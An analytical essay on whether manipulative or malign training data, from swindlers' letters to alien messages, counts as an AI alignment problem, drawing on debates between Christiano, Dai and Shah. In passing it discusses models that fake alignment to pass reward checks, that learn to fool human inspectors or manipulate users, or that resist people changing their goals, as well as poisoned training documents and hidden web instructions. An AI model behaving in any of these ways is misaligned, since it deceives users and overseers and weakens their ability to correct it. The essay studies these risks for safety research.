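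Senders may also have ordinary reasons to help strangers. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano discussed what message humans could leave for another intelligent species that might evolve on Earth after humanity died out. The message could explain how to organise institutions that don't kill everyone, and warn about AI alignment, while leaving out hints that would speed up dangerous weapons. Such advice leaves the decisions to its readers, unlike a program that takes over. But Turchin notes that even a warning against a physics experiment could be a trick to keep humanity from a useful technology.

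### How far human data resemble an alien message

An alien sender may be millions of years ahead of its readers, so their failure to find a trap is weak evidence that there isn't one. Human authors have no such advantage over other humans, and a future AI might be much more capable than the people it learned from. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* imagines receivers who are more capable than the senders. People on Earth receive about four million bits over six weeks from beings outside their universe, and infer far more from the message than the senders expected.

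Greater ability helps a system most when it consults a source, because the system can examine an answer before acting on it. Ability helps less when the system learns from a source, because training shapes the judgement it would use to examine that source. A more capable system trained to imitate a swindler might only become better at swindling. The comparison with alien messages also becomes more relevant as developers train models on text from other AI systems, some of which already persuade people more effectively than champion debaters.

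The methods for learning which advisers to trust need repeated experience, so they can work for human sources but not for a single message from space. People have been checking each other's claims for thousands of years, and a publisher who doubts a translator can hire another, and can stop using one who has been caught cheating. Nobody has compared earlier messages from the same alien sender with what happened afterwards, and the first serious mistake could leave no chance to learn from it.

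The two sources also differ in their intended targets. The aliens aim their message at any civilisation that receives it, though they know nothing about humans in particular. Human manipulators know human weaknesses very well, but they aimed nearly all of the text they wrote before language models existed at other people. An old French pamphlet may corrupt its translator, and through her an AI, but its author wasn't trying to influence an AI. Such text is less dangerous than the comparison suggests, and refusing all of it would be excessive. The comparison applies better to documents that attackers plant in training data and to web pages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Developers can avoid some of these by using text from before such attacks became worthwhile, but they would lose more recent knowledge.

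People don't currently rely on alien messages, so throwing one away would only mean giving up a possible benefit. But language models get most of their abilities from human data, so Christiano's first option, to agree not to use the source, is unrealistic for human data as a whole. Developers can refuse particular sources or limit how a system uses them, but they have to accept some risk of manipulation.

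Finally, a ban on running an alien program fails if one group breaks it, because the resulting AI could take over. Manipulative human data don't usually have such consequences. If one company trains a chatbot on dishonest sales calls, its own customers suffer most, and other companies can learn from the mistake. Each company can improve its data without waiting for the rest, although it may lose business to less careful competitors. This difference would shrink if AI systems became powerful enough for one of them to take control. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone, like the least cautious receiver of an alien program.

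## Whether the problem belongs to alignment

Christiano argued in 2018 that someone could solve the alignment problem without saying how to learn from a useful source that may manipulate. Yet if a developer trains an AI on a swindler's letters and the AI becomes dishonest, most people would say that the developer has an alignment problem. Christiano was proposing a way to divide up the work, so whether "alignment" is the right label matters less than whether anyone works on the part he left out.

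### Christiano's argument

Christiano made his case in several replies to Dai and never set it out formally. It rests on four premises:

1. The problem of malign data sources arises with or without AI.
2. If a problem would also arise for a secure human in the AI's place, it isn't part of the alignment problem.
3. The aim is to find aligned equivalents of particular AI techniques, not of every way to gain power.
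4. Each malign source needs its own solution, which depends on the details of the source.

The techniques he had in mind in 2018 were forms of reinforcement learning, including the kind used in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself. He hoped to give developers a safe alternative to those techniques. If they also wanted their AI to learn from human experts, they would have to handle the extra danger themselves, just as they would if they used an AI design from an alien message or a risky way of generating electricity.

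Christiano granted that his own definition of alignment covers learning from a malign source, because the result is a malign AI, and said he should state his aim more carefully. Dai had also quoted Ajeya Cotra's description of iterated amplification, in which she hoped that the finished system would stay aligned and perform as well as the best AI, provided that its non-learned parts, such as search, also preserved alignment. Christiano said this proviso was meant to cover things like not learning from a malign data source, but agreed that it was "slightly misleading" if humans are such a source.

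He also thought the problem wasn't particularly important. He had discussed it with a few people, and most hadn't considered it before and were sceptical. Their reaction is some evidence about what people mean by alignment, but little evidence about how dangerous the problem is, since people can easily overlook a real problem.

### Problems that exist without AI

The first premise is true, since apprentices learned dishonest habits from their masters long before computers existed. Christiano thought a definition of alignment that included such problems would be too broad, much like one that included physics problems that would exist anyway.

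Dai preferred a broader definition from Arbital, an online reference work, that alignment research covers how to develop advanced AI so that running it has good results. Christiano asked whether this included making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions also lead to better results. If it did, the definition would no longer distinguish alignment from capability. Dai thought alignment should include improving at least the kinds of prediction where mistakes could be catastrophic.

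Dai also suggested that alignment research should include problems AI doesn't create if AI makes them much worse, or if some feature of AI design might be the best way to solve them. The second condition is too broad, because a well-designed AI might be the best way to cure cancer. The first is more reasonable. Electricians have to prevent fires caused by faulty wiring, even though fires existed before electricity.

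Malign data sources probably meet the first part of Dai's rule, because a model trained on a dishonest salesman's calls can talk to far more customers than he could. The problem is old, but AI developers have made it larger and are in the best position to limit it.

### What a secure human would still face

Christiano proposed the secure-human test when Dai asked him what his alignment problem included. An aligned AI may still have to do dangerous things, such as building another AI or founding an organisation with a mission that nobody can change. A human in its place would face the same dangers, so he left them out of the problem. He didn't define "secure", but he presumably meant a person whom nobody can turn against the people they are helping. The test also allows for a very intelligent human or a large group of humans.

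The problem clearly falls outside alignment when a system only consults a source. An aligned AI could pass on a swindler's investment advice in good faith, just as a secure human could.

Learning from the source gives a different result. A secure human who reads a thousand of the swindler's letters may come to believe some false things, but by assumption she won't start cheating her clients. An AI trained to imitate the letters might start cheating, and since the secure human wouldn't, under Christiano's test this is an alignment problem. He could reply that the AI should be compared with a human apprentice, who might well pick up the swindler's habits, but such an apprentice isn't secure.

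The test therefore supports the exclusion for consulting a malign source but not for learning from one, although Christiano had described such a source as a possible problem in both cases. This result is consistent with his concession that learning from a malign source counts as an alignment problem under his definition.

Christiano drew a similar line in December 2018 by distinguishing two human roles in iterated amplification. Trainers teach the system to reason corrigibly, and users are the people it is supposed to help. He usually pictured the trainer as something like a Google engineer and the user as someone visiting google.com. He said intent alignment required solving the trainers' safety problems. Developers would have to make the trainers' failures rarer and use the trainers' work in ways that tolerated the remaining failures. He described the users' safety problems as "something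 else altogether".

On this account, a translator corrupted by a pamphlet is part of the alignment problem if developers train the system's basic reasoning on her judgements, but not if the finished system only hires her to translate.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) also counted the trainers' failures as part of the problem. He assessed each proposal partly by its "outer alignment", meaning whether people would like a system that actually pursued its training objective. For a version of iterated amplification, outer alignment depends on how a huge tree of humans consulting each other would behave. He considered it a valid concern that some of those humans might follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

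### Motive, competence and urgency

The secure-human test relies on distinguishing an AI's motives from its competence, a distinction Shah defended. He thought a well-meaning but incompetent AI would make mistakes, though it would be much less likely to cause human extinction. He could also easily imagine a person who was trying to help him, but not one who could work out the ideal behaviour for his goals and carry it out. He expected small faults in an AI's motives to do limited harm if it accepted correction, whereas a small error in a formal goal can be disastrous once a system optimises for it. He acknowledged that the distinction was informal and that researchers had done little work based on it.

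Dai agreed that the distinction could be useful, but he objected that it moved urgent problems out of alignment and into competence, which made them look less important. His examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. He felt that even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense implied that he agreed with Christiano's priorities.

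Christiano accepted this criticism. He had originally written that he disliked broader definitions partly because they included less urgent problems. He now said he shouldn't have written this, because it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities. He didn't think it was obvious that alignment should come before the problems Dai had raised, but he still wanted separate names for the two so that people could compare them. In a later exchange with Dai, he called their disagreement about the value of different kinds of work mild. He intended to keep working on intent alignment because he knew a lot about it that would be hard to pass on.

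Shah defended the priorities at greater length. He thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people work out their values and avoid drastic actions in the meantime. He was less hopeful about protecting people from manipulation, because it takes great skill and there may be no time to acquire it. He first said that this problem was further away and so less urgent, but when Dai asked why, he withdrew the reason and said it had come from an intuition. He then suggested that aligned AIs as capable as the manipulators might be able to defend people, though he acknowledged that defence could be much harder than attack.

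Shah expected these problems to need mostly social solutions. If an AI does what its operators want, and they don't care about being manipulated, a better training method won't make the AI more careful than they are. Dai asked why this didn't make alignment less urgent too, since people who could coordinate well enough to prevent manipulation could also coordinate to delay AI until someone had solved alignment. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and would be hard to stop, whereas rules about how to use future AI wouldn't have to overturn existing habits. This answer was more convincing in 2018 than it is now, when many people and companies depend on AI systems.

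Shah concluded that he and Dai had partly been discussing different questions. Shah was asking how to get AIs to do what people want, and Dai was asking how to make the future go well. Malign data sources bear on both. A model that learns to swindle has a bad motive, so it falls under even Shah's narrower question. When a well-meaning model believes a swindler, the failure is incompetence, which is the kind of problem Dai feared researchers would neglect.

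### Competing with reinforcement learning

A safe AI technique is of limited use if developers can get much better results from a dangerous one. Christiano wanted the extra resources his scheme required to become negligible relative to the total as AI systems grew. For example, if an unaligned system requires C units of resources and aligning it requires another √C, alignment adds 10% when C is 100 and 1% when C is 10,000. He said he would be pessimistic if the extra resources stayed at a fixed multiple of the original, such as one or ten times. If they grew faster than the resources required by the unaligned system, he would consider the approach doomed.

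Dai thought this ambition was incompatible with leaving out malign data sources. A competitor could use a minor variation of iterated amplification in which workers saw whole sentences instead of smaller pieces, and get much better translations. He considered it a kind of cheating to compare Christiano's scheme only with competitors who weren't allowed to do this. He concluded that the scheme could at best be aligned or match the best available performance, but not both.

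Christiano replied that he was only trying to compete with a particular set of techniques, so that developers who would have used one of them could use his safe alternative instead. This aim is consistent, but it makes success less valuable, since a company that refused to learn from human experts might lose its customers to one that learned from them. Christiano acknowledged that people would face a series of alignment problems, one for each technique, and that even after solving his, they could "still easily die" because their AI failed to solve the next one.

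Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's overall optimism. At the time, Christiano expected AI risk to reduce the value of the future by only 10–20%. Dai pointed out that many things could go wrong in matching even one technique, and that researchers would then have to match more advanced ones.

They also disagreed about whether iterated amplification could match reinforcement learning at tasks that need creative insight. People can't explain how they have such insights, so Dai doubted that they could split the work into parts. Christiano answered that the system could search for solutions as AlphaZero does. If a solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million possibilities. With a model that can already handle ten choices in one step, the system only has to try the 1,024 ways of making the first ten and let the model complete each one. Developers then train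 a faster model to imitate the whole search, and use it on longer problems.

Dai objected that the workers can't see which shortcuts the model has learned from small problems, so they may not be able to apply those shortcuts to larger ones. Saunders suggested asking the model how likely each partial solution was to lead to a complete one, and searching the most promising first. He wasn't sure this would fully solve the problem.

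A wide search is itself dangerous because it may find a harmful answer that looks good to an imperfect judge. Christiano counted this danger as part of his problem, since an aligned equivalent of reinforcement learning has to search without introducing malign optimisation.

Dai's most basic objection was that reinforcement learning has no clear boundary. A sufficiently capable agent could learn to run any program, including any other kind of AI, so competing with reinforcement learning would mean competing with every possible AI technique. He couldn't see how to separate the thinking an agent has learned to do from an AI technique it is running.

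Christiano replied that he wanted an aligned version of the optimisation the training algorithm performs, not of everything the trained agent later decides to do. He considered the agent's choice to use an outside aid out of scope.

This distinction works well when an agent decides to consult an expert after training, but it is harder to apply when the agent does so during training. Suppose developers let an assistant search the web during training and reward it for answers that people like. The assistant chooses which pages to read, but the training algorithm strengthens whatever habits earn approval. If repeating claims from persuasive pages earns approval, the assistant will learn to repeat them. The manipulation comes from an outside source, but the training algorithm makes its effects on the assistant's behaviour last.

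### A separate solution for each source

Christiano's fourth premise is plausible for his cases, human translators and alien messages. But the differences between these cases don't show that the problem lies outside alignment, just as needing different drugs for different infections doesn't put their treatment outside medicine.

Some defences also work across different kinds of data. For example, correct health advice greatly reduced the misalignment a model had learned from insecure code. But misalignment that seems gone can return when a prompt resembles the original data, so developers have to know what those data looked like to test for it. This gives some support to Christiano's view that the details of the source matter.

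### What pretraining changes

AlphaZero learned from its own games, so it had no human data source that could be malign. With systems like that as the standard, Christiano could reasonably treat human data as an optional addition. Developers of leading language models now pretrain on human text and then adjust the result with reinforcement learning, so an aligned equivalent of the whole process would have to include the text.

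The third premise still allows researchers to choose which technique to match, but it no longer supports the exclusion. A researcher who matches only the reinforcement learning stage must get a pretrained model from somewhere else, and can't promise that the finished AI will be aligned. If she matches the whole process, malign text becomes part of her problem. Developers could once satisfy the proviso about malign sources by leaving out human data, but doing so now would remove the source of most of their system's abilities.

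Limiting the overseer to short queries is also less useful with a pretrained model, which has already learned from whole books. Short queries may protect the overseer from corruption, but they can't remove what the model has absorbed from people who wrote with no such limit.

The secure-human test also becomes harder to use, because it applies to an agent that already has aims when it encounters a difficult situation. Before pretraining, a model has no aims for a source to corrupt, and the pretraining text helps form any aims it later has. Someone could apply the test to the finished assistant, but any damage to its motives would already have happened.

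The other two premises still hold. People learn from manipulators even without AI, and different sources may need different solutions. Christiano could still be right that the problem isn't particularly important, since pretraining on human text does harm only if the harmful parts affect the finished system. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that they can, and that some of the effect lasts through later training. But the models were small, and most of the text that made them worse came from people who meant no harm.

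The change shows more in what researchers now study than in direct replies to Christiano. Tice and colleagues treat the choice of pretraining text as a way to align a model. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues ask how to keep a pretrained predictor from inferring a malign author. Both groups treat the source as part of the problem, without needing to settle how Christiano's definition applies to it.

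### Systems that know little about people

Developers could instead try to keep human data out of the system. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, asked safety researchers to put more effort into designs that don't model people. A human model, in their sense, is anything a system learns about how people think, behave or judge results, such as a predictor of whether someone will approve of a plan. They noted that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop such models than one trained in a virtual world.

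Their main argument is that passing an independent check is weaker evidence of quality when the AI has learned how to pass it. Suppose an AI designs transport networks for a new city, and human inspectors approve all of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. If half of the plans are good, an approved plan is good with probability 91%. If the AI has learned what convinces inspectors, the inspectors might approve 80% of the bad plans, and the probability falls to 56%. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. A high mark is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

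Removing human models wouldn't completely solve this. If developers keep repairing a system until its plans pass inspection, they may also select for plans that fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this pressure to be weaker, because it acts between versions of the system rather than throughout its training.

They also worried about programming errors. A mistake that reversed the goal of a system whose only goal was solving puzzles might make it bad at puzzles, but the same mistake in a system built around human preferences might bring about what people most want to avoid. Even without such a mistake, if a system accurately represented its users' values, other people could try to control it by threatening what those users valued.

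These dangers don't require a malign source. An honest psychology textbook can teach an AI which mistakes people tend to make, and the AI could use that knowledge to manipulate them. Avoiding human data would therefore protect against more than malign sources, but the AI would also lose more of the useful information.

Kumar and Garrabrant recognised several difficulties with avoiding human models. Without knowing about people, a system can't easily work out what they want from a vague request. Even puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. The best way to perform some tasks may be to copy human abilities, but these could carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. The translator's skill raises the same problem. They didn't regard their arguments as conclusive, and thought developers should decide early whether to model humans very well or not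 at all.

Shah identified the main argument against avoiding human models. People can make an AI safer by overseeing how it thinks, but an AI overseen this way is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy them. Developers who avoid human models might therefore have to give up this oversight, which could do more for safety than keeping the AI ignorant of people would.

Hubinger described a proposal of this kind called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. He thought such a system could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for major diseases. But it might build another model that did think about the outside world. It also couldn't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking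 about them. He warned that it might speed up the development of other AI systems without making them safer.

Another proposal in Hubinger's survey, microscope AI, would keep the human data but limit what the model does. Developers would train a model only to predict the data, check that it wasn't pursuing any goals, and then study its internal workings to learn what it had discovered. People would consult the model in this way but make the decisions themselves. A malign source might still give those people false beliefs, but it could affect the world only through them. The approach would be too slow for jobs that need many small decisions, and Hubinger wasn't sure whether developers could separate predicting from pursuing goals.

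### Human weaknesses as part of the task

Dai thought AI designers should take responsibility for more than Christiano thought they should. He explained why in two December 2018 posts, which the forum LessWrong lists under the heading *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to mislead them, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations, and that AI could easily take them outside it.

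If Dai was right, designers shouldn't assume that humans are safe and then try to prove that each more capable AI trained by those humans is safe too. Christiano's inductive argument for iterated amplification has this form. Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and had tried to allow for this by limiting what his overseer would see. Dai worried that the weakness might be much more widespread than most safety researchers assumed.

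He distinguished accidental harm to people's values from deliberate attacks on them. An aligned AI might do accidental harm by giving people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or by offering them entertainment they couldn't resist. A deliberate attack could come from an unaligned AI, or from one faithfully helping someone else. For example, Alice's aligned AI might help her manipulate Bob if she could gain by it.

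Dai thought that attackers would have an advantage. An AI trying to change Bob's mind can check whether Bob now agrees with it, so it can improve with practice. An AI trying to protect Bob has no equally simple measure of success, because nobody knows exactly how to separate manipulation from useful discussion. It could cut Bob off from everyone else, but this would prevent him from learning anything that might improve his values. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit part of this argument, since persuasion was easy to measure and the participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

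Shah pointed out that people can reason explicitly, and may notice when an unusual situation is confusing their intuitions. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. Another commenter trusted instinct more, since it can stop someone from acting on a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai replied that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience. He doubted, for instance, that anyone could know by gut feeling whether to shut down a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures had evolved.

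One of Dai's proposals treats actual humans as a data source that may become malign. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to the considered values of idealised humans, such as detailed simulations of people in a safe and familiar environment. These simulations would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime, because their views are good evidence of what the idealised humans would say. If manipulators later corrupted the real people, a sufficiently capable AI could stop relying on them and work out the idealised humans' values directly.

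Shah worried that sheltered humans might be poor judges of situations they had never experienced. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable until he volunteered to undergo it. Christiano replied that the idealised humans could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement. Unlike in real life, nobody would force an experience on them before they were ready.

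A more serious difficulty is that Dai's AI would have to resist real people who tried to change its ultimate goal, since a manipulator might have corrupted them. If its designers had specified that goal badly, the same resistance would stop honest people from correcting it. Christiano's corrigible AI has the opposite weakness of accepting correction from its users even after someone has manipulated them. Neither AI could distinguish, from a request alone, a person correcting a mistake from one passing on someone else's manipulation.

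Christiano made less ambitious suggestions for protecting users: studying what corrupts people's values, building AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and changing institutions so that manipulative technologies have safer default settings. Developers could work on all three without first agreeing on what counts as alignment.

### Choosing where reinforcement learning starts

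Recent research on the characters, or personas, that models adopt gives alignment researchers more reason to care about early training. Tan (2026) suggested that such research could help with "seeding" reinforcement learning. He argued that developers can't easily give good feedback on a model's motives. A sufficiently capable model that only pretends to be aligned behaves the same way as one that is, so rewards based on behaviour can't favour the aligned model.

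If two models earn the same rewards, which one developers get may depend on the model's character before reinforcement learning. Pretraining text helps form that character, so a malign source could affect the result even if later training worked as intended. This reverses Christiano's 2018 priorities, when he concentrated on reinforcement learning and left the choice of data to others.

It is hard to tell how far AI companies have adopted this view. Tan suspects they have alignment research that they can't publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. He suggested this might be why Anthropic had given so little detail about how it shapes Claude's motives. Outside researchers can test small models of their own, but they don't know what text the leading models learned from, so they can't say how much of those models' character came from that text and how much from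 later training.
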